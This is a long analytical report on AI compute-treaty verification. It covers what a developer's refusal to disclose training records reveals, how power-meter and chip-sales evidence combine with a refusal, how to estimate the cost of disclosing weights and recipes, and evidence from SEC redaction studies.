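The closest available estimate of how widely disclosure costs vary comes from the earnings forecasts that Bertomeu and colleagues analyzed. The standard deviation of those costs was 2.3 times their mean, whereas in an exponential distribution the two are equal. If secrecy costs had the same ratio and followed a normal distribution, as that estimate assumes, the cutoff for a 90 percent standard would be about $164 million. The two kinds of cost may not be very similar, since many of those firms gain from disclosing their forecasts, and few AI developers would say they gain from disclosing their training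 logs.

### Refusals that do not come from secrecy costs

Some compliant developers cannot produce the records because they have lost their logs or because a national law forbids handing over customers' data, and no penalty can push r below their share. If that share is 2 percent, 18 of the 900 compliant developers fail to produce the records even when disclosure would do the others no harm. The posterior probability that a refusing developer is a violator then cannot exceed 85 percent, so a verifier that requires 90 percent can never rely on a refusal alone.

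Violators, for their part, may not always refuse. Some will hope that the verifier misreads the logs, and others may confess in return for a lighter penalty. If g is the share of violators that refuse, then

posterior odds = prior odds × g/r

The likelihood ratio g/r is how many times more often violators refuse than compliant developers do. The critical innocent refusal rate falls in proportion to g. If half of violators disclose, the critical rate for a 90 percent standard falls from 1/81 to 1/162, and the posterior in the base case falls from 23 to 13 percent. If the verifier can read the records, it gains more than it loses, because it has direct proof against the violators that disclosed.

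The ratio can even fall below one. A developer that carried out its illegal run at a hidden site can share the logs of its declared runs without exposing the violation, and may want to look cooperative. Suppose only 20 percent of violators refuse such a request, while 37 percent of compliant developers refuse it in order to protect their methods. A refusal then lowers the probability of a violation from 10 percent to about 6. A verifier should therefore ask whether the requested file would have exposed the suspected violation before drawing any conclusion from a refusal.

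Violators can also switch from plain refusal to excuses, much as a guilty suspect in a criminal trial can tell a false story instead of staying silent. Stein and Seidmann (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argue that a right to silence protects innocent suspects who cannot back up their true accounts. If courts punished silence, guilty suspects would invent stories, and courts would then discount every uncheckable story, including the true ones.

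A developer that really has lost its logs is in the same position as these suspects. If the verifier treats refusal as guilt but accepts lost records as an excuse, violators will claim to have lost their records, and the honest developer will be harder to believe. The argument is weaker for a developer that has complete logs and wants to keep them secret. It can prove its innocence but has decided that doing so would reveal too much, so a rule against drawing conclusions from silence would mainly protect its trade secrets.

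### Leading and smaller developers

A single value of r for the whole industry hides large differences between companies. Suppose leading developers have a prior of 20 percent because they train close to the limit, and half of the compliant ones would refuse in order to protect advanced methods. Suppose also that smaller developers have a prior of 5 percent and few secrets worth copying, so only 5 percent of the compliant ones would refuse.

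| | Prior (v) | Innocent refusal rate (r) | Factor by which a refusal multiplies the odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 20% | 50% | 2 | 33% |
| Smaller developer | 5% | 5% | 20 | 51% |

Before either company answers, the leading developer is four times as likely to be a violator as the smaller one. After both refuse, the smaller one is the more likely violator, because it has little innocent reason to refuse. If secrecy costs are exponentially distributed and the penalty is $1 billion, these refusal rates correspond to mean secrecy costs of about $1.44 billion for leading developers and $334 million for smaller ones.

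If the two groups were equally large and the verifier used one average rate for both, it would put the posterior at 36 percent for every refusal. That is slightly too high for the leading developer and far too low for the smaller one.

Separate rates are more accurate but awkward to apply. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the verifier would find a violation against the smaller company but not the larger, although both refused the same request. Companies with valuable secrets could in effect refuse freely, so every developer would have reason to exaggerate the value of its secrets to be judged with the leaders. The verifier would therefore need evidence of secrecy costs from someone other than the developer's own lawyers.

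The smallest developers may instead be hard to assess because they keep poor records. Larger developers are more likely to have what the verifier wants, but they also have more to lose by showing it. To see how these tendencies combine, we can return to the 0-to-1 scale of a developer's treatment and assume that the lowest 5 percent in each group are violators, and that developers without records are as likely as others to have complied.

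| | Chance of having the records | Secrecy cost (c) | Share that stay silent | Probability that a silent developer is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 70% | 0.02 | 56% | 9% |
| Mid-sized developer | 95% | 0.05 | 28% | 18% |
| Leading developer | 99% | 0.40 | 80% | 6% |

A refusal is most informative when it comes from a mid-sized developer, which keeps good records and has ordinary secrets. Among American companies between 2004 and 2016, the chance of publishing a forecast similarly rose with capital investment, then fell among the heaviest investors. Large projects give managers more private information about the future, but also more plans that a competitor could use. A verifier that extrapolated from refusal rates among small and mid-sized developers would expect leading developers to be the most open, and would greatly overestimate how strongly their refusals suggest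 a violation.

### Acting on a refusal that proves little

In the base case, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 10 to 23 percent. That is far too low to support a finding of a violation, but a verifier needs much less certainty to investigate further. Suppose an investigation costs $10 million, including the disruption to the developer, and catching a violation is worth $60 million to the parties. If the investigation would catch any violator, it is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above about 17 percent, so the refusal makes it worthwhile.

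Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous findings, which would suit an unexplained refusal. The verifier first asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control. It can then investigate the facility more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. If doubts remain, it can ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. People, starting with the developer's own employees, would then see material that only automated programs had examined before.

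In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. The parties could also impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, so that no developer could commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous ones. In the base case, more than three quarters of the developers that refuse are innocent, which is a good reason to start with the least burdensome steps.

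An innocent developer might offer to pause a cluster to show good faith. This would prove little, because a violator facing the same $1 billion refusal penalty would also accept a pause costing $600 million to escape it. Bertomeu and colleagues prove that firms unable to afford disclosure can in theory reveal their value through public spending that nobody verifies, but in their solution such a firm spends exactly as much as it gains from being believed. A developer that did the same would give up the full $1 billion and be no better off than if it had accepted the penalty.

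Repeating the request does not help much either. Unless the secrecy cost or the penalty changes, a compliant developer whose cost exceeded L the first time will refuse every time, just as a violator will. If the developer refuses five times, the last four refusals therefore add no evidence, and the posterior stays at 23 percent. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 for each refusal would wrongly raise it to 94 percent.

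### Adding evidence from power meters and chip records

Evidence that does not depend on the developer's cooperation can add much more. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method of recognizing training from a power meter outside the operator's control. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so a facility's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large run.

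An alarm is therefore about 96 times as likely when a large run is under way as when none is. Suppose a site has declared no training, and any large run there would be a violation. If the prior probability of a violation is 10 percent, the alarm raises it to 91 percent. If the developer then refuses to open its logs, as 37 percent of compliant developers would, the probability rises to 97 percent. The alarm and the refusal together meet a 95 percent standard, though neither does alone. With the alarm, a refusal meets that standard even if up to 56 percent of compliant developers would refuse, compared with 0.6 percent without it.

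The verifier must count the alarm only once. If a power reading prompted the request for the logs, as in the dispute over the undeclared run, the prior already includes it. The verifier must also decide in advance how to treat repeated recordings. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated results for a whole day of observation, and caught at least 87 percent of runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, even against the most effective way of hiding they tried.

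Multiplying the two likelihood ratios also assumes that compliant developers that set off the alarm are no more likely to refuse than other compliant developers. That may be false. Other workloads with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector, and a developer running one for a permitted but highly secret project would be more likely to refuse. If 80 percent of the compliant developers that set off the alarm would refuse, the combined probability is 93 percent, below the standard.

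The detection rates come from simulated power traces and may not hold in a real data center. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used measurements, though from a single chip, and distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. A verifier cannot calculate a likelihood ratio directly from that figure, because it combines missed training runs with false alarms and the ratio requires a separate rate for each.

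Research on legal proof offers one way to allow for such gaps. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) considers a murder case with strong evidence of motive and opportunity but no body, and suggests raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1 when important evidence is missing. A power of one half reduces the alarm's ratio from 96 to about 10, and the combined probability in the first calculation from 97 percent to 75 percent. No formula gives the right power for a detector that nobody has tried at a full-size facility, so the parties would have to agree on a power before a dispute arose.

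Chip records can show whether a developer had enough chips for the suspected run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, on the reasoning that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million could be in hidden clusters, and ownership alone does not show who used a chip or for what.

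Koopmanschap and Barten also judge that satellites can find most data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide the sites. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold rests on one analysis, and a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill could also draw a steady load this large.

Records like these can help as well as harm a developer that refuses. Suppose the suspected run needed 20,000 chips, but sales and rental records suggest that the developer never had access to more than 5,000. Because the records might be incomplete, suppose also that a violator's records would show so few chips one tenth as often as a compliant developer's would. In the base case, the probability of a violation then falls from 23 percent after the refusal to about 3 percent, even though the developer has disclosed no logs.

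## Estimating the cost of revealing weights, architectures and training logs

A verifier that wants to judge a refusal needs a figure for the developer's secrecy cost, and the developer's own figure will not do. A simple formula splits the claim into parts that outsiders can check:

c = p × V + h

Here p is the chance that disclosure causes a leak, V is what the developer would lose from the leak, and h is the handling cost, which covers producing the data and supervising its use. If V is $10 billion and p is 10 percent, the expected loss is $1 billion. A handling cost of $20 million for engineers, lawyers and a secure room raises the total only to $1.02 billion. That is slightly more than the base case's refusal penalty of $1 billion, so a compliant developer would refuse.

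### Filling in the formula

The verifier should first list who would see the data and who might get it from them. If there is a 10 percent chance that one rival obtains a file, at a loss of $4 billion, and a further 1 percent chance that the file becomes public, at a loss of $10 billion, the expected loss is $400 million plus $100 million, or $500 million.

The cost of disclosure should include only leaks that the disclosure itself causes, so poor security weakens a developer's claim that disclosure would be costly. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a thief will take the secret from the developer's own computers whatever the verifier does, and an independent 10 percent chance of a theft from the verifier. Disclosure then adds only 7 percentage points to the risk, because in 30 percent of cases the secret would have been stolen anyway. For a $10 billion secret, the expected loss from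 disclosure is $700 million rather than $1 billion.

V depends on what the recipient could do with the data that it could not do already, and on how long the advantage would last. The expected loss also depends on when a leak happens. The $1 billion figure applies if any leak happens immediately. If the secret's value falls 13-fold over a year, and the 10 percent risk of a leak is spread evenly over that year, the expected loss is about $360 million.

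Handling is a small part of the total cost for a leading developer, but it can be the largest part for a company with few secrets. If a small developer's files are worth $50 million and have a 2 percent chance of leaking, its expected loss is $1 million. Paying ten engineers to handle the files for three months could cost more.

### What each record gives away

Weights are the most immediately useful of the three kinds of data. With enough chips, a thief can run the stolen model the same day, or train it a little further to remove its safeguards. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights fill about a terabyte, so the owner has some chance of noticing the transfer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that weights also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

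An architecture description or training recipe can be only a few pages long. A rival can't run it, but can use it to train its own models more cheaply. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of roughly threefold a year. In theory, a rival one year behind could therefore use stolen methods to train a model for $1 billion that would otherwise cost $3 billion.

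Recipes are also harder to guard. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An inspector who comes to understand a training method will still remember it after the visit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal such methods, and the experts they consulted thought that human spying and weak personnel procedures were highly feasible routes for attackers of every skill level.

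Training logs vary widely in how much they reveal. From the total chip time, a rival can learn how much computing power the developer has. A detailed log may also show which data sources the developer used and in what proportions. It may include failed experiments too, which a rival could then avoid repeating.

The access a verifier needs depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues give the examples of a cap on the operations used in training and a maximum score on a test of some dangerous ability. Checking the score requires running the model but not keeping a copy, while checking the cap requires much less access.

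| Record | Main value to a rival | Needed to check a compute limit | Not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Running or adapting the model at once | Copies for re-running a sample of the work, on computers both sides trust | A copy that the verifier keeps |
| Architecture and recipe | Cheaper training of its own models | Number of weights in use per token | Design of the layers, training methods |
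| Training logs | Computing capacity, data mixture, failed experiments | Chip time and tokens for every job | Data sources, results of experiments |

The logs have to include the chip time of failed experiments. Otherwise a developer could split an illegal run into pieces and call each one an experiment. But the verifier doesn't need to know what the experiments found.

A developer that claims a secrecy cost should therefore count only the information requested. Suppose a developer values its weights, recipe and logs at $10 billion together, but the facts needed for a compute check would be worth only $500 million to a rival. If the chance of a leak is 10 percent, the secrecy cost is $50 million plus handling costs. A claim of $1 billion, which is 10 percent of the full $10 billion, would cover far more information than the verifier needs. The larger figure becomes relevant if the verifier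 doubts the developer's summary of those facts and wants to compare it with the full logs.

### What a frontier secret is worth

The cost of the final training run usually underestimates V, because most of a developer's spending goes elsewhere. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's database to estimate that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

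A rival that knew which ideas had worked could avoid part of that $4.5 billion. If such savings are large, companies behind the frontier should spend a greater share of their research computing budget on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI.

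MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, a lower bound, if the final runs exclude its video models. Estimates from three companies, with wide margins of error, aren't enough to establish how much a stolen recipe would save a rival. A developer that claims the whole $4.5 billion is assuming that the rival would need no experiments of its own.

Developers also pay for research staff. An older Epoch AI estimate puts staff at 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, so repeating the work from scratch would cost about 1.4 to 2 times as much as the hardware and energy alone.

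Anthropic's spending on computing has grown quickly. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

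A company of Anthropic's size could plausibly have a secret worth $10 billion, though that is still a very large claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11 percent. Ten billion dollars is about 55 days of that revenue, or more than five quarters of that operating profit. If a leak drove customers away, the company would lose less than the revenue from them but more than the operating profit, because it would save the cost of serving them but has already paid for its research. A developer that claims $10 billion should be able to say which customers it would lose, and for how long.

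Rivals may already have obtained some of this value through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. This doesn't require weights or logs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose, and Denain and Wu mention this as a possible reason for MiniMax's low research spending. V should exclude whatever a rival can learn by asking the model questions, since the developer exposes that information by selling access.

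Lawsuits occasionally put a price on technical secrets. In 2018 Waymo accepted Uber shares worth about $245 million to settle its claim that Uber had taken its designs for self-driving cars. Waymo had estimated its damages at about $1.9 billion, nearly eight times as much. Because Waymo might have lost at trial, it may have settled for less than the secrets were worth. Even so, the gap is a reason to be skeptical of an owner's valuation.

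### How likely a leak is

No international inspectorate holds frontier AI secrets yet, so there is no record of leaks from one. The nearest evidence concerns the developers' own defenses. In 2024, RAND published a five-level scale for the protection of model weights. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 criminal gangs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

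OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3, according to security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 and summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Skilled hackers working for a government could probably get in. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the same report placed both companies below level 3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, had guessed that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few starting on level 4. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice does not reach the top of the scale.

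Intruders can break into an AI lab without government backing. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts how the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts.

A security level describes which attackers a company can stop, but doesn't give the probability of theft. Still, the ratings make it hard for a developer to argue that only an inspection would expose its weights to foreign intelligence services. They are less relevant when the developer fears a leak to a commercial competitor, which would usually not dare to hack a rival but might hire a former inspector.

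The verifier can also be less secure than the developer. It would be a new target, and one that held files from several developers would attract more effort from attackers than any single company. If its computers are at security level 2 and the developer's are at level 3, criminal gangs that could not have stolen the weights before may now be able to. Developers can reasonably ask about the verifier's security before handing anything over.

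### How the cost falls with age

AI secrets lose value unusually fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

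The fall starts at 66 percent a quarter and slows to 32 percent after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. That premium is much of what secrecy protects. If the value of a set of weights followed the same path, waiting one quarter would cut the expected loss on the $10 billion secret from $1 billion to $340 million. The delay would also give a violator three more months.

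This rate is an imperfect guide to how quickly secrets lose value. It measures what customers pay for a given level of performance, and a developer's income from a model may fall more slowly than its price because cheaper models attract more customers. Estimates of the price decline also vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and others of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. At 3.23-fold a year, a $10 billion secret would still be worth about $3.1 billion after a year.

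Evidence from freely available models suggests that weights lose their value quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. Few people would pay much for stolen weights if they could download an equally good model.

Recipes probably stay valuable longer, because a developer reuses its best methods from one model to the next, so a two-year-old log may describe a technique that is still in use. RAND's figure for efficiency gains gives a rough alternative rate of decline. If methods improve threefold a year, the advantage from knowing last year's methods might shrink about threefold too.

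The table below applies both rates to the $10 billion secret and shows how much the recipient matters. The chances and the $4 billion that a single rival could take from the developer are assumptions.

| Recipient | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed when new | Expected loss, new | One year old, weights (13-fold decline) | One year old, recipe (threefold decline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 100% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $770 million | $3.3 billion |
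| One rival | 100% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $310 million | $1.3 billion |
| International body | 10% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $77 million | $330 million |
| National regulator | 2% | $10 billion | $200 million | $15 million | $67 million |

Disclosing to a national regulator instead of an international body lowers the cost of disclosure as much as waiting several months does. If compliant developers' average cost were $200 million, it would be just below the $228 million at which a violator's refusal can no longer be distinguished from a compliant developer's under a 90 percent standard.

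Age reduces the cost of revealing weights even more. After a year, the developer would lose less by publishing them than by paying a $1 billion refusal penalty. After two years, showing them to the international body would cost about $6 million in expected losses from leaks, less than the $20 million spent on handling. A refusal at that point would need a different explanation, such as the developer protecting a recipe that the weights would reveal.

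### Harm to other people

So far V has covered only the developer's own losses. A leak could also harm people who have no stake in the company, for instance if criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals. Suppose a leak would cause $50 billion of expected harm to others. If disclosure carries a 10 percent chance of a leak, it imposes $5 billion of expected harm on them, five times the developer's private cost.

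Developers would want to include risks to national security in the estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that some insights might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, so protecting them is a matter of national security as well as commerce. Harjas fears that if an AI system able to do research on its own were stolen, the United States would lose its lead, and American companies would lose the time that lead gives them to work on safety.

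A verifier can reply that the developer already exposes the public to the risk of theft by building the model behind level 3 defenses, so here too only the risk that verification adds should count. Verification also prevents harm, which should be weighed against the danger of a leak. An international body would have trouble using the argument about national leads, because Beijing would not regard the loss of an American lead as a harm. The parties could more easily agree to count harms that both fear, such as help for terrorists.

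The parties should include harm to others in the total they use to decide whether a request is worth making. The verifier needs a different total to judge what a refusal reveals. It has to predict how compliant developers behave, so it should count harm to others only as far as that harm changes their decisions, through conscience, legal liability or damage to their reputation.

Safety and commercial motives for secrecy are hard to separate. *On closed-door AI safety research* discusses safety work that would also help others build more capable models. A laboratory can have a good reason to keep such work from the public and still want the benefit for itself. A developer that says disclosure would endanger the public is more convincing if it also restricts its own use of the method or pays for stronger protection than its commercial interests require.

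### Checking a claim against behavior

An exaggerated cost estimate makes a developer's refusal look innocent and may also persuade the verifier to ask for less. The verifier is tempted to underestimate the cost, because it does not bear the loss from a leak and a low figure makes broad requests easier to justify. If a developer assumes a 20 percent chance of leaking a secret worth $20 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion. A verifier that assumes a 2 percent chance and a value of $3 billion gets $60 million, and neither set of assumptions is absurd.

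More documents from the developer may not be enough for a verifier to estimate the cost of disclosure. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* studies two competing laboratories that can share evidence of a danger, though each may think the other is exaggerating. Selecting evidence to make the danger look worse can undermine trust, and a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify it alone. A developer that chose which documents to offer in support of secrecy would meet similar suspicion. Decisions that it made for other reasons, before the dispute began, will be better evidence.

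Past publication is the easiest to check. A developer that published the architectures of its last three models will struggle to justify a claim that the number of layers in the fourth is worth billions. Publication delays also suggest how quickly a developer expects its secrets to lose value. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A company content to publish after six months presumably expects most of the commercial value to have gone by then. If the value fell 13-fold a year, about 28 percent would remain after six months, and if it fell threefold, about 58 percent would remain.

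However, companies choose what to publish, and they release the information that harms them least to disclose. The methods they withhold are likely to be the valuable ones, so the comparison works only between similar kinds of information. Companies can also stop publishing for reasons unrelated to rivals. A former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in the same essay found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

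An estimate of the cost can also be checked against which outside companies the developer already trusts. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax rents all of its research computing from cloud companies, and that Z.ai appears to rent most of what it uses. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Google's cloud, although Google has a competing model. These arrangements set an upper limit on the cost of sharing with that kind of recipient. If a developer saves $200 million a year by using a host's computers instead of building its own, it must expect to lose less than $200 million a year through leaks from the host.

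The ceiling doesn't necessarily apply to a verifier. A cloud company that leaks data can owe damages and would lose other customers, and its technicians may never see the weights in readable form. An inspector's job is to read the files, and some inspectors may work for a rival state. Contractors and outside engineers who handle training logs are more like inspectors, because they also have to understand what they see. A developer that gives them full access under an ordinary confidentiality agreement should explain why inspectors under the same terms would be much more dangerous.

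Security spending provides a third test. Suppose a new system would cut the chance of theft by 5 percentage points a year and cost $100 million. If the secret is worth $10 billion to its owner, the system would prevent $500 million of expected losses, so the owner should buy it. If the owner declines, one explanation is that it values the secret at less than $2 billion.

Weak security can have other explanations. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety commitments, notes that strong security is costly and expects companies to abandon their current plans for it. Much of the burden is not direct spending. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the strictest protections for methods would involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversation. A company in a race might reject these protections because they would slow its research,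 even if its secrets were worth as much as it claimed. Skipping easy measures is better evidence against a claim. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most organizations that handle sensitive AI methods could quickly adopt the two lowest levels of protection, and a developer that has not done so will struggle to defend a $10 billion figure.

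## Whether secrecy claims hide bad news: evidence from company filings and experiments

Listed companies in the United States often claim that disclosure would hurt them, and anyone can look up how they fared afterwards. A company that signs an important contract has to file a public copy with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. It may black out only passages that would help competitors and are immaterial to investors. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) call these conditions inherently contradictory in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*. SMU Cox's *Redacted*, an article about their research, gives the example of a contract that set prices and quantities for an aloe vera gel product. Such figures could help competitors undercut the seller, but they could also help investors forecast its profits.

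Until 2019, a company needed the SEC's permission to redact parts of a filing. *Redact When Competitors Act* (Tian and Yu, 2018) describes the procedure. The company sent the SEC a complete copy with the sensitive passages marked, argued for hiding them, and filed a redacted version for the public. The SEC could approve the request, narrow it or refuse it. Approval lasted at most ten years.

Redactions are easier to interpret than ordinary silence, because a blacked-out passage proves that the company has the information. But the company's stated reason doesn't help distinguish honest redactions from dishonest ones. Tian and Yu checked a random sample of 100 SEC orders and found that companies had cited the same legal exemption in all 100 requests, the one covering trade secrets and confidential business information.

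### Using short sellers to detect bad news

From April to September 2017, Tesla lost $955 million and asked the SEC to keep an unusually large number of contract terms confidential, which led to almost 3,000 redactions. It may have been protecting the terms from other carmakers or hiding bad news from its shareholders. *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?* (Bao, Kim and Su, 2022) examines this question across many companies.

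Researchers cannot see what bad news managers are keeping to themselves, so they need a substitute. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, and earlier studies found that they know much of what managers know. Short interest measures how many of a company's shares they have sold in this way. Some of it has nothing to do with bad news, so Bao and colleagues removed the part that other factors explain and kept the rest, the residual short interest. They took this method from an earlier paper, Bao, Kim and colleagues, in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*

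The researchers describe their checks on the measure in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. When a company's residual short interest is high, its shares tend to do unusually badly afterwards. Its insiders buy less of its stock on balance, and the company buys back less. Its accounts are also more likely to contain serious misstatements that it later corrects downward.

Companies with high residual short interest in one quarter made more redaction requests in the next. This link remained after Bao and colleagues controlled for competition in products and in technology, which might have explained it by both attracting short sellers and giving companies more to protect. The link was stronger where managers had less to fear from lawsuits, where chief executives had more to gain from a high share price, and where institutional investors monitored the company less closely. Trade secrets alone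 can't easily explain these differences, since a secret's value to a rival doesn't depend on whether the chief executive owns shares.

The researchers also found that redaction requests made when residual short interest was high preceded poor earnings and share returns, while those made when it was low preceded good ones. This pattern is consistent with partial pooling. If silence had unraveled completely, only companies with the worst news would redact, and if every redaction protected a real secret, hidden bad news would not make requests more common.

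The good results are harder to explain if every company faces the same disclosure cost, because then only the weaker companies would withhold information. They make more sense if costs differ and some of the strongest companies have the most to protect. A verifier should expect the same pattern among AI developers, and should not assume that a developer that refuses has a mediocre record.

Residual short interest is outside evidence that helps distinguish redactions that hide bad news from honest ones, even when companies all give the same excuse. A power meter could do the same for refusals. As an illustration, suppose 30 percent of redactions hide bad news, and residual short interest is high for 60 percent of these but for only 20 percent of the honest ones. A redaction then has a 56 percent chance of hiding bad news if residual short interest is high, and an 18 percent chance if it is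 low.

The measure captures what traders suspect about a company as a whole, so it cannot show what the redacted text contains. A troubled company might redact a real formula and then do badly for an unrelated reason. Short sellers can also be wrong, and they may miss bad news that only managers know.

Bao and colleagues also found that companies with more redaction requests were at greater risk of a share-price crash in the following year, mainly because of requests made when residual short interest was high. The crashes alone are weak evidence that investors had been too trusting, because the shares of a company hiding bad news would fall once the truth came out even if investors had priced redacting companies correctly on average. Short interest also helped predict the poor returns, which is stronger evidence of misplaced trust because short interest is public and investors could have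 used it to mark those shares down earlier.

### Weak companies may have more to protect

Verrecchia and Weber (2006) found in *Redacted Disclosure* that companies were more likely to redact their filings if they were in a competitive industry or losing money, and less likely if they were issuing long-term debt. Redaction by loss-making companies looks like an attempt to hide bad news. The debt result suggests that companies become more open when they need something from the people reading their filings.

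Loss-making companies may also have more to fear from competitors. Tian and Yu found that redactions in new contracts increased when a company's products more closely resembled those of new rivals and when competing products were changing faster. New rivals made a difference only when they had more cash or less debt than the established company. Financial weakness can therefore give a company both more bad news to hide and a higher secrecy cost. A verifier that treated financial weakness as a sign of concealment would be hardest on the compliant developers most vulnerable to better-funded rivals.

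Tian and Yu also found that companies that redacted information later gained market share and market power and had higher stock returns, but only where the threat from rivals was high. The gains were concentrated among companies that redacted research and licensing contracts. They warn against concluding that redaction caused the gains. Still, the pattern is consistent with these companies having had something worth protecting, and it suggests that a secrecy claim about technical methods is more credible than one about routine business terms.

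Technical contracts can hide bad news too. Bao, Gong and Su studied trades by company insiders after redacted filings. Insiders' sales yielded higher profits over the next six months, particularly when the contracts concerned research, licenses or royalties, or when the company had private bad news or trade secrets. Their purchases seemed intended more to signal confidence in the company than to exploit what they knew.

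Other traders seem to notice that someone knows more than they do. Verrecchia and Weber found that when companies redacted, the gap between buying and selling prices widened, specifically the part that protects dealers against better-informed traders. Fewer shares changed hands, and large trades moved the price more. Dealers can widen the gap without deciding whether the hidden news is good or bad.

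The SEC examined redacting companies more closely. Using records from 2006 to 2018, Kolev, Lee and Neamtiu found that these companies were 7 percent more likely to receive a comment letter, in which the SEC questions a company about its filings, and that the exchanges took longer to resolve. Some of this scrutiny was deserved, because redacting companies also under-reported other commercially sensitive facts that the rules required, such as who their major customers were and how much those customers bought. A verifier whose request is refused could likewise check whether the developer's routine declarations are complete, which costs much less than a new inspection.

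### When companies no longer needed permission

In April 2019 the SEC began letting companies redact contracts without asking permission first. Thompson and colleagues used the change to study the effect of the earlier oversight. They first looked at filings from January 2007 to April 2019, and found that share prices absorbed new information more slowly in the 253 trading days (about a year) after a redacted contract was filed than after a complete one. Insiders also traded more shares immediately after redacted filings. Neither should happen if the redacted passages are immaterial.

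After the change, redactions became 23 percent more frequent and the extra insider trading grew. Prices adjusted no more slowly than before. Thompson and colleagues conclude that at least some redacted information matters to investors, and that reducing oversight may not serve them.

The 23 percent rise doesn't show how many of the new redactions were dishonest. Suppose 40 of every 100 redactions hid bad news before 2019. After the rise, the same companies would make 123 redactions. If all 23 extra ones were honest, the share hiding bad news would fall to 33 percent, and if none were, it would rise to 51 percent. According to SMU Cox, the companies most likely to start redacting had high profits, heavy research spending and many contracts to file, which suggests they had real secrets to protect. The growth in insider trading shows that the hidden information was valuable, but not whether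 it was bad.

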